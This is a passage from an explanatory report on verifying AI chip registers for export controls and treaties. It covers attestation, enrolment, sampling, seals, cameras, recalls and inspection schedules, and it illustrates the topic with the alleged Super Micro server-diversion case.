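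- **Completeness:** P(accept | the chip in A issued the key) = 1 − ε
- **Security:** P(accept | another chip issued the key) = ε

Here ε is at most 1/2^l, and the designer chooses l. With l = 20, the verifier would make either mistake at most about once in a million attempts. Ordinary attestation is complete in this sense but not secure.

The definition assumes that the verifier and the chip are both honest. The problem is still hard because a chip cannot detect which machine it is in.

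#### Presence attestation

One approach has the chip report something about its surroundings that the examiner can also see. *Presence attestation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017) divides this into an existence check and a residence check. The existence check establishes that some genuine chip is taking part. The verifier encrypts a new secret key k so that only that chip can read it, and the chip returns a signed answer that depends on k. Malware can forward these messages but never learns k.

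The residence check then establishes where that chip is. Software under the chip's protection reads a sensor directly, so the operating system can't substitute false data, and uses k to authenticate the result. Zhang and colleagues built three versions:

- **Location:** the software reads the GPS receiver and the user compares the position with a map. This fails if the attacker's device is nearby or the attacker fakes the GPS signal.
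- **Scene:** the user points the device's camera at something unpredictable, such as a random number on a whiteboard, and checks that the same picture comes back. An attacker can defeat this by showing the picture on a screen in front of a distant device.
- **Sight:** the verifier's laptop displays a random picture and measures how long the device takes to photograph it. A relay has to photograph the picture, display it again and photograph it a second time, which takes longer.

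In the sight version, the laptop's screen took 16 milliseconds to draw a picture. The camera started a new frame every 33 milliseconds and took another 33 to deliver it. An honest device therefore needed at most 16 + 33 + 33 = 82 milliseconds, while a relay with similar equipment needed at least 98. A longer version sent pictures in both directions.

| Version | Limit | Honest device, 50 runs | Relay |
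|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 82 ms | 50.1 to 81.7 ms | 110.0 to 164.0 ms |
| One picture each way | 164 ms | 108.5 to 156.3 ms | 220.3 to 275.1 ms |

The device was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a webcam. The relay used ordinary digital cameras to film one screen and show the picture on another. Every honest run passed, and every relay attempt failed.

An operator could do much better than that. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user has the device in hand and that nobody has modified its hardware. An operator who hid a very fast camera and screen in the machine would add only a few milliseconds of delay, and would often stay under the 82-millisecond limit. The two-way version is meant to catch fast equipment, but according to its designers' formula, it is certain to catch the fastest relay only if the screen is slower than the camera, and in the prototype the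 screen was faster.

#### A finger as the challenge

Because an attacker with similar equipment can repeat a machine's challenge elsewhere, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues use a human finger as part of the challenge:

1. The examiner touches the verifier's fingerprint sensor. The verifier finds 20 characteristic points, such as places where a ridge ends.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge and encodes it as a polynomial, a curve that any ten points on it determine completely. It places the finger's 20 points on the curve, mixes in 200 false points and sends them all.
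3. The examiner touches the sensor on the device under test, which has a direct connection to the protected part of the processor.
4. The chip uses the new print to pick out the real points, recovers the challenge and signs it.

A distant chip also receives the 220 points, but it doesn't have the finger. With the recommended settings, wrong fingers almost never passed, but the right finger failed one time in five, so the examiner sometimes has to try again. Recovering the challenge took about 1.1 seconds on the prototype.

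This method also assumes that the hardware hasn't been changed, but an operator could replace the sensor with one that sends the print to site B. AI servers don't normally have fingerprint sensors or cameras either. An inspector can still borrow the idea of delivering the challenge in a way that reaches only the object on the table. With an accelerator, the most direct way may be to take it out of the operator's server and plug it into the inspector's own computer.

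### Platform certificates

Computer makers already issue certificates that record which chip they put in which machine. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, calls them platform certificates. The maker signs a list of the machine's parts together with a reference to the TPM's endorsement certificate. This links the TPM to the machine it left the factory in.

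A 2022 guide from NIST, the American standards institute, shows how buyers can check new laptops and servers for counterfeit, tampered or unexpected parts. The maker stores information about the parts in the device itself, and the buyer validates it with commercial and open-source tools.

The buyer's software also needs a reliable way to find out which parts are actually in the server. NCC Group (2021), a security firm that reviewed Dell's system, notes that the system's inventory of parts has no challenge and response of its own. The inventory comes from the management controller, a small separate computer inside the server. Dell's tool therefore requires a strong attestation from the controller before it checks anything else, and then relies on the controller's inventory of the other parts. NCC Group thought this could improve as the makers of those parts add their own attestation.

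AI accelerators can already sign with their own keys. A certificate for an AI server could list each accelerator's public key next to its serial number, and a replica with a copied sticker would then fail verification because it lacks the matching private key. But a platform certificate describes the machine as it left the factory. If the operator replaces a broken accelerator, the certificate is out of date until somebody examines the new part and issues a new certificate.

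### How Apple enrols its servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a more thorough process, for the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone:

1. During manufacturing, Apple makes an inventory of each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. Staff seal the server and activate a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams examine it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
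4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that derive from a unique number in the server's Secure Enclave, its security processor.
5. A customer's device checks the certificate and refuses to send data to a server without a valid one.

The process is meant to defend against an attacker who can reach the hardware and break some of its protections. Apple wants large-scale tampering to be very expensive and likely to be discovered, but it doesn't claim that tampering with a single server is impossible. It also limits how many requests any one server can decrypt.

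A regulator could copy most of Apple's process. Taking the images before shipment gives the data centre teams something to compare the servers with, and issuing the certificate last means that a server that fails a check never gets one. However, Apple designs, owns and runs these servers, and the process protects its customers against outsiders and rogue employees. If a regulator suspected Apple itself, the main safeguard would be the outside observer, whose usefulness would depend heavily on what they were allowed to see.

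In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, an append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the system. Anyone who checks the ledger can detect an attempt to delete or alter an old entry. For parts that could leak customers' data, the software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to forge the attestation.

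Such a ledger would stop an operator from quietly changing a register after an inspection. But it would also preserve any wrong entries, and Apple didn't explain in the announcement how it examines Google's machines before it enters them.

### An enrolment procedure for AI chips

Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for enrolling AI chips under an agreement or export rule. The procedure below combines published methods with steps inferred from the attacks. It assumes the operator or the chipmaker has already compiled a register, which the inspector has to test. To build a register from scratch, the inspector would skip the random draw and examine every chip.

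| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The operator hands over a list of every chip's key, serial number and position, and can no longer change it. | Inferred |
| 2. The two sides draw chips from the list at random. | Inferred |
| 3. The inspector isolates the chosen machine or chip from all networks. | Published for personal devices by Parno and by Ding and Tsudik, who find it insufficient or impractical |
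| 4. The inspector connects a trusted device. | Published for TPMs and for processors with TEEs |
| 5. The device sends a nonce and checks the signature and certificates. | Published as ordinary attestation |
| 6. The inspector records the key and serial number, and records or compares the hardware fingerprint. | Published in part: Tee and Happel propose recording fingerprints before sale |
| 7. The inspector takes images of the board and the chip's package. | Published by Apple for its own servers |
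| 8. The inspector signs a certificate that links these records. | Published by Apple and in platform certificates |

The operator has to hand over the list before the draw. Otherwise it could correct the entries for the chosen chips and leave the others wrong. To keep either side from biasing the draw, each could pick a secret number, send the other a hash of it, and reveal the number only after both hashes have been exchanged. The two numbers together would then determine which chips are inspected. Nobody should move any hardware between the draw and the inspection.

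#### Isolating the chip

Cutting the server's network cables isn't enough if the operator's software still sits between the inspector and the accelerator, because that software could use a hidden radio. Putting the accelerator into the inspector's own computer, inside a shielded box, is safer. The slot in that computer then works like Parno's dedicated port, and a fake module cannot reach site B. In many AI servers the accelerators share one large board, so the inspector might need a box big enough for the whole board.

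Ding and Tsudik consider shielding unrealistic for ordinary users because it costs money and needs special equipment, but an inspectorate could afford it. They also note that researchers have got data out of shielded computers. A relay would need to send the nonce out and get the signature back in while the inspector waits, so a strict time limit should make a slow leak useless. The inspector's computer can check the signature and most of the certificates offline, then use NVIDIA's service to check for withdrawn certificates after the test.

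#### Detecting a copied key

A decoy with a copied key would still pass inside the box, for the reason Parno gave when he rejected cutting the network. The hardware fingerprint helps detect such a decoy because the box prevents the operator from forwarding the seed to the real chip. If Tee and Happel's program has recorded the chip's answers at the factory, the inspector can run one or two seeds in about six seconds and compare the answers with that record. To pass, the decoy would have to simulate the chip or resemble it very closely.

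Images make a crude replica easier to spot and might show that somebody has opened the package. They also give the next inspector something to compare the chip with.

The hardest case is a genuine chip whose key the operator has already copied. The chip's key, fingerprint and appearance are all correct, but a device elsewhere can use the copied key to answer challenges. Enrolment shows that the chip holds the key, but not that it holds the only copy. The inspector could avoid this problem with a fresh key, but an NVIDIA GPU's identity key is permanent.

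### How many chips to check

Let f be the share of chips that the register records wrongly, and n the number of chips the inspector draws. The chance that all n turn out to be correct is about

(1 − f)^n

If 1% of the entries are wrong, 298 random checks give about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the probability of missing them all is 0.99^298, or about 5%. The size of the fleet hardly matters. For the same chance, an inspector who never draws the same chip twice needs 294 checks in a fleet of 10,000 and 298 in a fleet of 100,000.

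The share of wrong entries matters far more. At site A, 1% is 100 accelerators, which can do 2,400 chip-hours of hidden work a day. If a violation would take at least 500 accelerators, 59 checks are enough. But if the operator has falsified only ten entries, 298 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and it would take about 2,600 to reach 95%. A regulator therefore has to decide how small a violation it needs to catch before it can set the number of checks.

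The inspector also has to spread the checks across the hall's servers. Opening 38 servers and testing all eight accelerators in each (304 in total) would be convenient, but if the 100 wrong entries are concentrated in 13 servers, it has only about a one-in-three chance of finding any of them.

One wrong entry doesn't prove that anybody cheated. An operator that made ten typing errors in a register of 10,000 entries would have the same 26% chance of being found to have a wrong entry as one that falsified ten. The parties should agree beforehand how to respond to a mismatch, for example by checking a second, larger sample. Sampling the register can't reveal the unregistered chips at site B.

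### At the factory or on site

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to start a register of chips. Operators can declare their chips and let inspectors count them, or monitors can record the chips as they leave the fabrication plant. In both cases, someone then has to keep track of the chips.

The factory is the better place to record keys. The chip has had no owner who could have copied its key, and the maker handles and tests every chip anyway. Recording fingerprints there also takes no time away from the chip's later work, and inspectors don't need to enter a data centre.

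But factory enrolment comes too late for chips already in use, and it can't show which server a chip will end up in. It also requires trust in the maker, which could keep copies of the keys if it generates them outside the chips. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would probably worry about chips from companies in the other's territory, and might want its own observers on the production line.

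On-site enrolment covers existing chips and lets the inspector record which processor, TPM and accelerators share a server, but the operator has already had the chips to itself, perhaps for years. For new chips, it is probably best to record keys and fingerprints at the factory and use visits to test a sample and record positions. Old chips have no factory fingerprint to compare with, so the inspector can find a mismatched key but has little protection against a duplicated one.

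### What the host will object to

Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately, but the access they require may be politically difficult to get. Fewer governments would have to agree to inspections if AI chips were concentrated in fewer countries, and Scher and Thiergart count this concentration as one effect of export controls.

Downtime is the easier objection to answer. If each check takes an inspector half an hour and stops the server for two hours, including shutdown and restart, 298 checks take 149 working hours, about a week for four inspectors. Even if every chosen chip is in a different server, the operator loses at most 4,768 chip-hours, or 2% of one day's work at site A. The loss could be greater if a training run across thousands of accelerators has to stop when one server drops out, so the host may reasonably ask for checks between runs.

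The operator would lose less than a quarter of a day's computing if inspectors examined all 10,000 accelerators, handling the eight in each server during a single stop of five and a half hours. The inspectors' time would be the larger burden, since the work would take 5,000 hours, or about six weeks for 20 inspectors. Ding and Tsudik list checking many devices at once as an open problem.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. The host's servers may contain the weights of an unreleased model or customers' data, so the host has good reason not to let a foreign inspector plug anything into them. Moving the accelerator to the inspector's computer helps here too, because the accelerator's working memory loses its contents without power and the inspector never connects to the host's server. The host may also suspect the inspector's equipment, so the inspectors could bring several identical sets and let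 the host choose one for the test and take another apart.

The host may not want inspectors to take away images of boards it designed itself. The inspectors can't keep just a hash of each image, because two photographs of the same board are never identical, so their hashes would not match. The images could instead stay on site in a safe that needs a key from each side to open. The inspectors would then leave with only the public keys, serial numbers, positions and test results, and the host could read the whole file before it left the building.

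## Keeping the record true after the inspection

Within a day of an inspection, the operator may have moved an enrolled chip, swapped it for another or set it to answer attestation requests for other chips. An American export case shows how far people may go to make a register look correct after the hardware has gone.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The defendants allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas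 to hide that servers were missing.

The replicas were meant to deceive Super Micro's own compliance team during an audit in August 2025, and later a Commerce Department inspector. Before the government inspection, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them.

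The television station KION reports that, according to the indictment, Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers for a compliance auditor who was elsewhere, at entertainment the buyer had paid for. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that the group allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and produced false leases to suggest the buyer had enough data-centre space. The defendants also pressed compliance staff to approve shipments, according to passages of the indictment in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

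Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He made the plea under a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, has not appeared in court. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027 (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026). The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

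### A label is not a binding

A serial-number sticker links a server to its register entry only while the sticker stays attached. A cryptographic challenge would have exposed these replicas immediately, because they had no working chip to sign the nonce. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming the result with an attestation from a powered-on chip.

A working decoy would pass that test. If each replica had held a small computer that relayed the nonce to the real server in China, the inspector would have had to time the reply or test the accelerator in isolation to detect it. If the decoy had held a copied key, those checks would not have been enough, and the inspector would have needed a hardware fingerprint.

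The servers were also supposed to be in storage, where landmarks don't help. Timing works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that it can't detect diversion during transit. An inspector at a warehouse has to unpack some servers and switch them on. A regulator could also limit how long chips may stay in their boxes.

### Seals and enclosures

A seal lets an inspector check a server without opening it. After enrolling server 17, the inspector closes its case with a seal, photographs the seal and records its number. If the seal is intact on the next visit, the processor, TPM and eight accelerators inside are probably still the ones in the record. Checking the seal takes a minute or two, whereas retesting all eight accelerators, at half an hour each, would take four hours, plus the time to shut the server down and restart it.

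The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses seals to monitor nuclear facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites more than 23,000 of these seals as evidence that such monitoring is routine. Scher and Thiergart estimate that tamper-evident seals or packaging for AI chips are one to five years away. They note that these measures help detect violators but don't prevent tampering, so an agreement would also need enforcement.

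An operator can defeat a seal by replacing it with a good copy. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) reconstructs how officials in the Russian town of Vlasikha could have opened sealed election bags. Each bag was supposed to have a unique number, but the factory had made two bags with each number. At most polling stations, somebody apparently just replaced the sealing tape and cleaned off the old adhesive with solvent. The study argues that seals are unsuitable for elections because the people who check them lack time for the necessary training. A professional inspectorate could train its staff, but it would still depend on the factory that made the seals.

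Random physical patterns are harder to copy than numbers. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) mentions seals with reflective particles as one of the methods that use physical randomness to keep anyone from reproducing a broken seal. The inspector compares the seal's pattern with an earlier photograph, much as a verifier compares a chip's fingerprint with the one on record.

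A fibre-optic seal sends light through a loop of fibre around the protected object, so a detector can register if the loop is cut between visits. But Williams, Britt and Humble (2015) explain in *A tamper-indicating quantum seal* that an attacker can intercept the light and send on an imitation, which is close to a relay attack on the seal. Their version uses pairs of entangled photons, particles of light with linked properties that an interceptor can't fully reproduce. They calculated that it would detect a false signal with a probability above 0.9999, with one false alarm in a billion ten-second samples. At that rate, seals on all 1,250 of site A's servers would raise about four false alarms a year in total. The equipment is probably a bigger obstacle, since every seal would need its own quantum optics or a share of a common system.

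An enclosure protects the whole surface of the hardware, not just the lid. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among proposed ways to verify compliance, and *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) is about using radio to protect a whole computer system. A regulator would want protection like this against physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

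Repairs make any seal awkward to use, because technicians break it each time and someone could swap another part during the repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, site A would replace about 45 accelerators a year, or nearly one a week.

An intact seal doesn't show where the server is, because the operator can move server 17 to site B without opening its lid. MIRI therefore treats guards, access controls and inspection as prerequisites for its proposed system, rather than relying on seals or signing keys alone.

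### Return visits

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection of exported chips could work. The company first sends its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check those credentials, compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the records, check the labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. They take photographs marked with the time and place, and report any discrepancies. The credential check is a direct response to the Super Micro case, in which a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

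Visits need a lot of labour. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports, because the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would be short of resources even with the $450 million requested for 2027. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. The risk that a company would pick a "friendly" auditor is a reason for the regulator, not the company under inspection, to make the choice.

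The operator can cheat between visits. Suppose it moves 1,000 accelerators to site B for a 30-day training run. If the inspectors come unannounced on four random days a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is 29%. With 12 visits, it is 64%. If the operator learns the dates in advance, it can plan around them. The draft treaty would require continuous on-site verification. It compares this with the American meat industry, where producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

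Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, meaning that even well-resourced buyers with links to a state would find it hard to evade. They acknowledge that the rating is based on their judgement and not on tests. The rating seems generous for an inspection that relies mainly on serial numbers, but more reasonable if the inspectors also challenge the chips and test some of them in isolation.

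### Fixed cameras

Permanently installed cameras can watch for movement between visits. The IAEA keeps its cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled ones to watch missile-engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald propose that each camera hold a cryptographic identity certificate and mark its footage with the time and place. Every camera should also be in view of another, so that nobody can cover or move one without being filmed.

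This is cheaper than regular visits, and the verifier needs access only while installing the equipment. However, IAEA-grade cameras aren't commercially available. The best commercial model Avellar and Grunewald found has a TPM and digital certificates, but they couldn't confirm that it records where and when it filmed.

A camera's certificate has the same limits as a chip's. A valid signature shows that footage came from a certain camera, but not that the camera was filming the declared hall. An operator could place a screen in front of the lens, or rebuild part of the hall elsewhere and move the cameras there. Real-time deepfakes are also a danger, mainly where the operator can feed false images into the system before the camera signs them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that monitor a boundary around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to defeat several systems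 at once.

Cameras are probably most useful at the doors and the loading bay, because a server that leaves the building has to pass them. They can't show which key is inside a server or what work it is doing, and somebody has to look at the footage in time. A talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining attestation with verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. Hosts may object to letting outsiders watch, so the parties would have to agree on what the cameras may show.

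### Video directed by an auditor

If fixed cameras aren't feasible, staff can carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives them instructions, such as to go to a certain rack, open a server, or hold up a code to show that the video is live. Afterwards, the auditor compares the serial numbers and layout with the records.

A session needs no travel and could happen within an hour of an alarm. The unpredictable instructions also make it much stronger evidence than the photos and videos that Sun allegedly supplied. But Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of both kinds of video as only medium, because a sophisticated operator can evade them. A good replica looks the same on video as a real server, and a live code doesn't prove that the staff are at site A.

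The auditor could link the picture to the attestation by having staff unplug server 17 on camera and checking that its eight accelerators stop answering. If the server on camera were an empty replica, the real one would keep answering from somewhere else and reveal the swap. The test would miss a replica containing a computer that forwards the auditor's requests to the real server, because unplugging the replica would stop the answers too.

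### Recalling chips at random

In a recall, owners send their chips to an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Commerce Department pick serial numbers at random from a register and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would identify each chip and return it. A missing or late chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to further investigation.

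Data centres already remove faulty accelerators, so an occasional recall adds little work. The department could lend a replacement in the meantime. The offices would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few countries where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate the method as highly effective, although nobody has used it for export controls yet.

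Someone could move the serial-number label to a different chip or send a replica. The receiving office can detect either better than an auditor on a video call, because it can check the chip's key and fingerprint in its own isolated computer.

The deadline is a weaker safeguard. It would catch an owner who had sold the chip to somebody abroad and couldn't get it back, but site B is only 300 km away, a few hours by lorry, so an operator could fetch a chip from there and still meet a 24-hour deadline. Avellar and Grunewald would require a well-known courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place. Cameras at site A's doors would also help by showing whether somebody had brought a chip in just before the courier collected it.

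For the same reason, a recall is a poor way to detect copied keys. If a decoy at site A holds the copy, the operator can switch the decoy off, send in the genuine chip from site B and pass every test. An inspector who arrives at site A unannounced and picks the chip in the rack gets the decoy.

### A schedule for site A

CSET advised pairing timing with visits, and Avellar and Grunewald would likewise start with timing and save visits for high risks and anomalies. For the 10,000 accelerators at site A, a schedule could look like this. Apart from the methods, all the details are illustrative:

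- Every day, the landmark times all 10,000 accelerators and checks their keys. Each server also reports which processor and accelerators it contains.
- Cameras watch the doors and the loading bay at all times.
- Once a week, an auditor directs a one-hour video session at ten randomly chosen servers.
- Once a month, the verifier recalls three accelerators.
- Four times a year, inspectors arrive unannounced, look at all 1,250 seals and test 59 accelerators in isolation, enough for a 95% chance of finding a decoy if there are 500.

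If each seal takes two minutes and each test takes half an hour, a visit takes about 71 working hours, or a little over two days for four inspectors. The visits and video sessions together take about 340 hours a year, roughly a fifth of a full-time job, not counting travel, camera review or investigations. The 36 recalls a year are fewer than the 45 or so accelerators that the operator would replace anyway.

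The parties should agree in advance on what happens after each kind of anomaly:

| What the verifier notices | First response | If there is still no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator replies after the 2-millisecond cut-off | Repeat the timing for a day | Check the door footage since its last good reply, then visit and test it |
| Every accelerator in a few servers is late, but the rest are on time | Directed video within the hour | Visit the next day and test all of them |
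| An accelerator stops answering | The operator reports the fault within a day and keeps the part | Recall the part, working or not |
| An accelerator appears in a different server from the one on record | Compare the repair log and view both servers by video | Visit and test both servers |
| A key answers while its chip is at the inspectors' office | Visit at once, because somebody has copied the key | Stop accepting any key from that server |
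| A seal is broken after an announced repair | View the repair by video and fit a new seal at the next visit | Test the server's accelerators |
| A seal is broken without notice or doesn't match its photograph | Test all eight accelerators and stop relying on the processor's key | Check every seal in the hall again |
| A door camera loses its picture | Time every accelerator and start a directed video session | Visit the next day |

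The one-hour limit for video matters because a lorry from site B would need at least three hours. The operator could bring the server back before the inspectors arrived the next day, but would have to take it past the cameras.

Repeating a late timing test before investigating saves a lot of work. If 0.1% of honest replies were late each day, ten accelerators in a fleet of 10,000 would fail daily. If failures on different days were independent, an accelerator somewhere in the fleet would fail two days in a row about once every 100 days. Real network faults can last longer than a day, but they usually affect many machines together, so a few servers that reply late while their neighbours reply on time warrant a faster response.

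An operator could declare a working accelerator dead and send it to site B, so the inspectors should collect broken accelerators or watch their destruction. If we are right to expect 45 failures a year, more than about 60 would be suspicious. But the figure of 45 comes from a single computing centre, and AI training may wear chips out faster.

If the verifier can't resolve its doubts at all, the draft treaty would require the operator to switch the hardware off. Inspectors or another approved method would then continually confirm that it stayed off.

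### What the schedule misses at site B

The schedule should detect an accelerator that moves to site B without leaving a copied key behind, usually within a day or two. A decoy with a copied key could go undetected for much longer, because it passes the daily timing check and only an inspector's fingerprint test is likely to expose it. If the operator had ten decoys, the 59 tests in one visit would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one.

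Nobody challenges or seals the 5,000 unregistered accelerators at site B, so they would never produce any of the anomalies in the table. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* also does not cover undeclared computing power, although its method provides evidence about how declared clusters are used.

The IAEA at first relied on inspecting individual declared facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to use a broad range of information about a state's nuclear capabilities instead of just checking what the state had declared.

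Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work as one way to restrict hidden machines. These chips would limit what an operator could do even in an undeclared data centre. But such protection faces major technical challenges, and it wouldn't affect ordinary chips already at site B.
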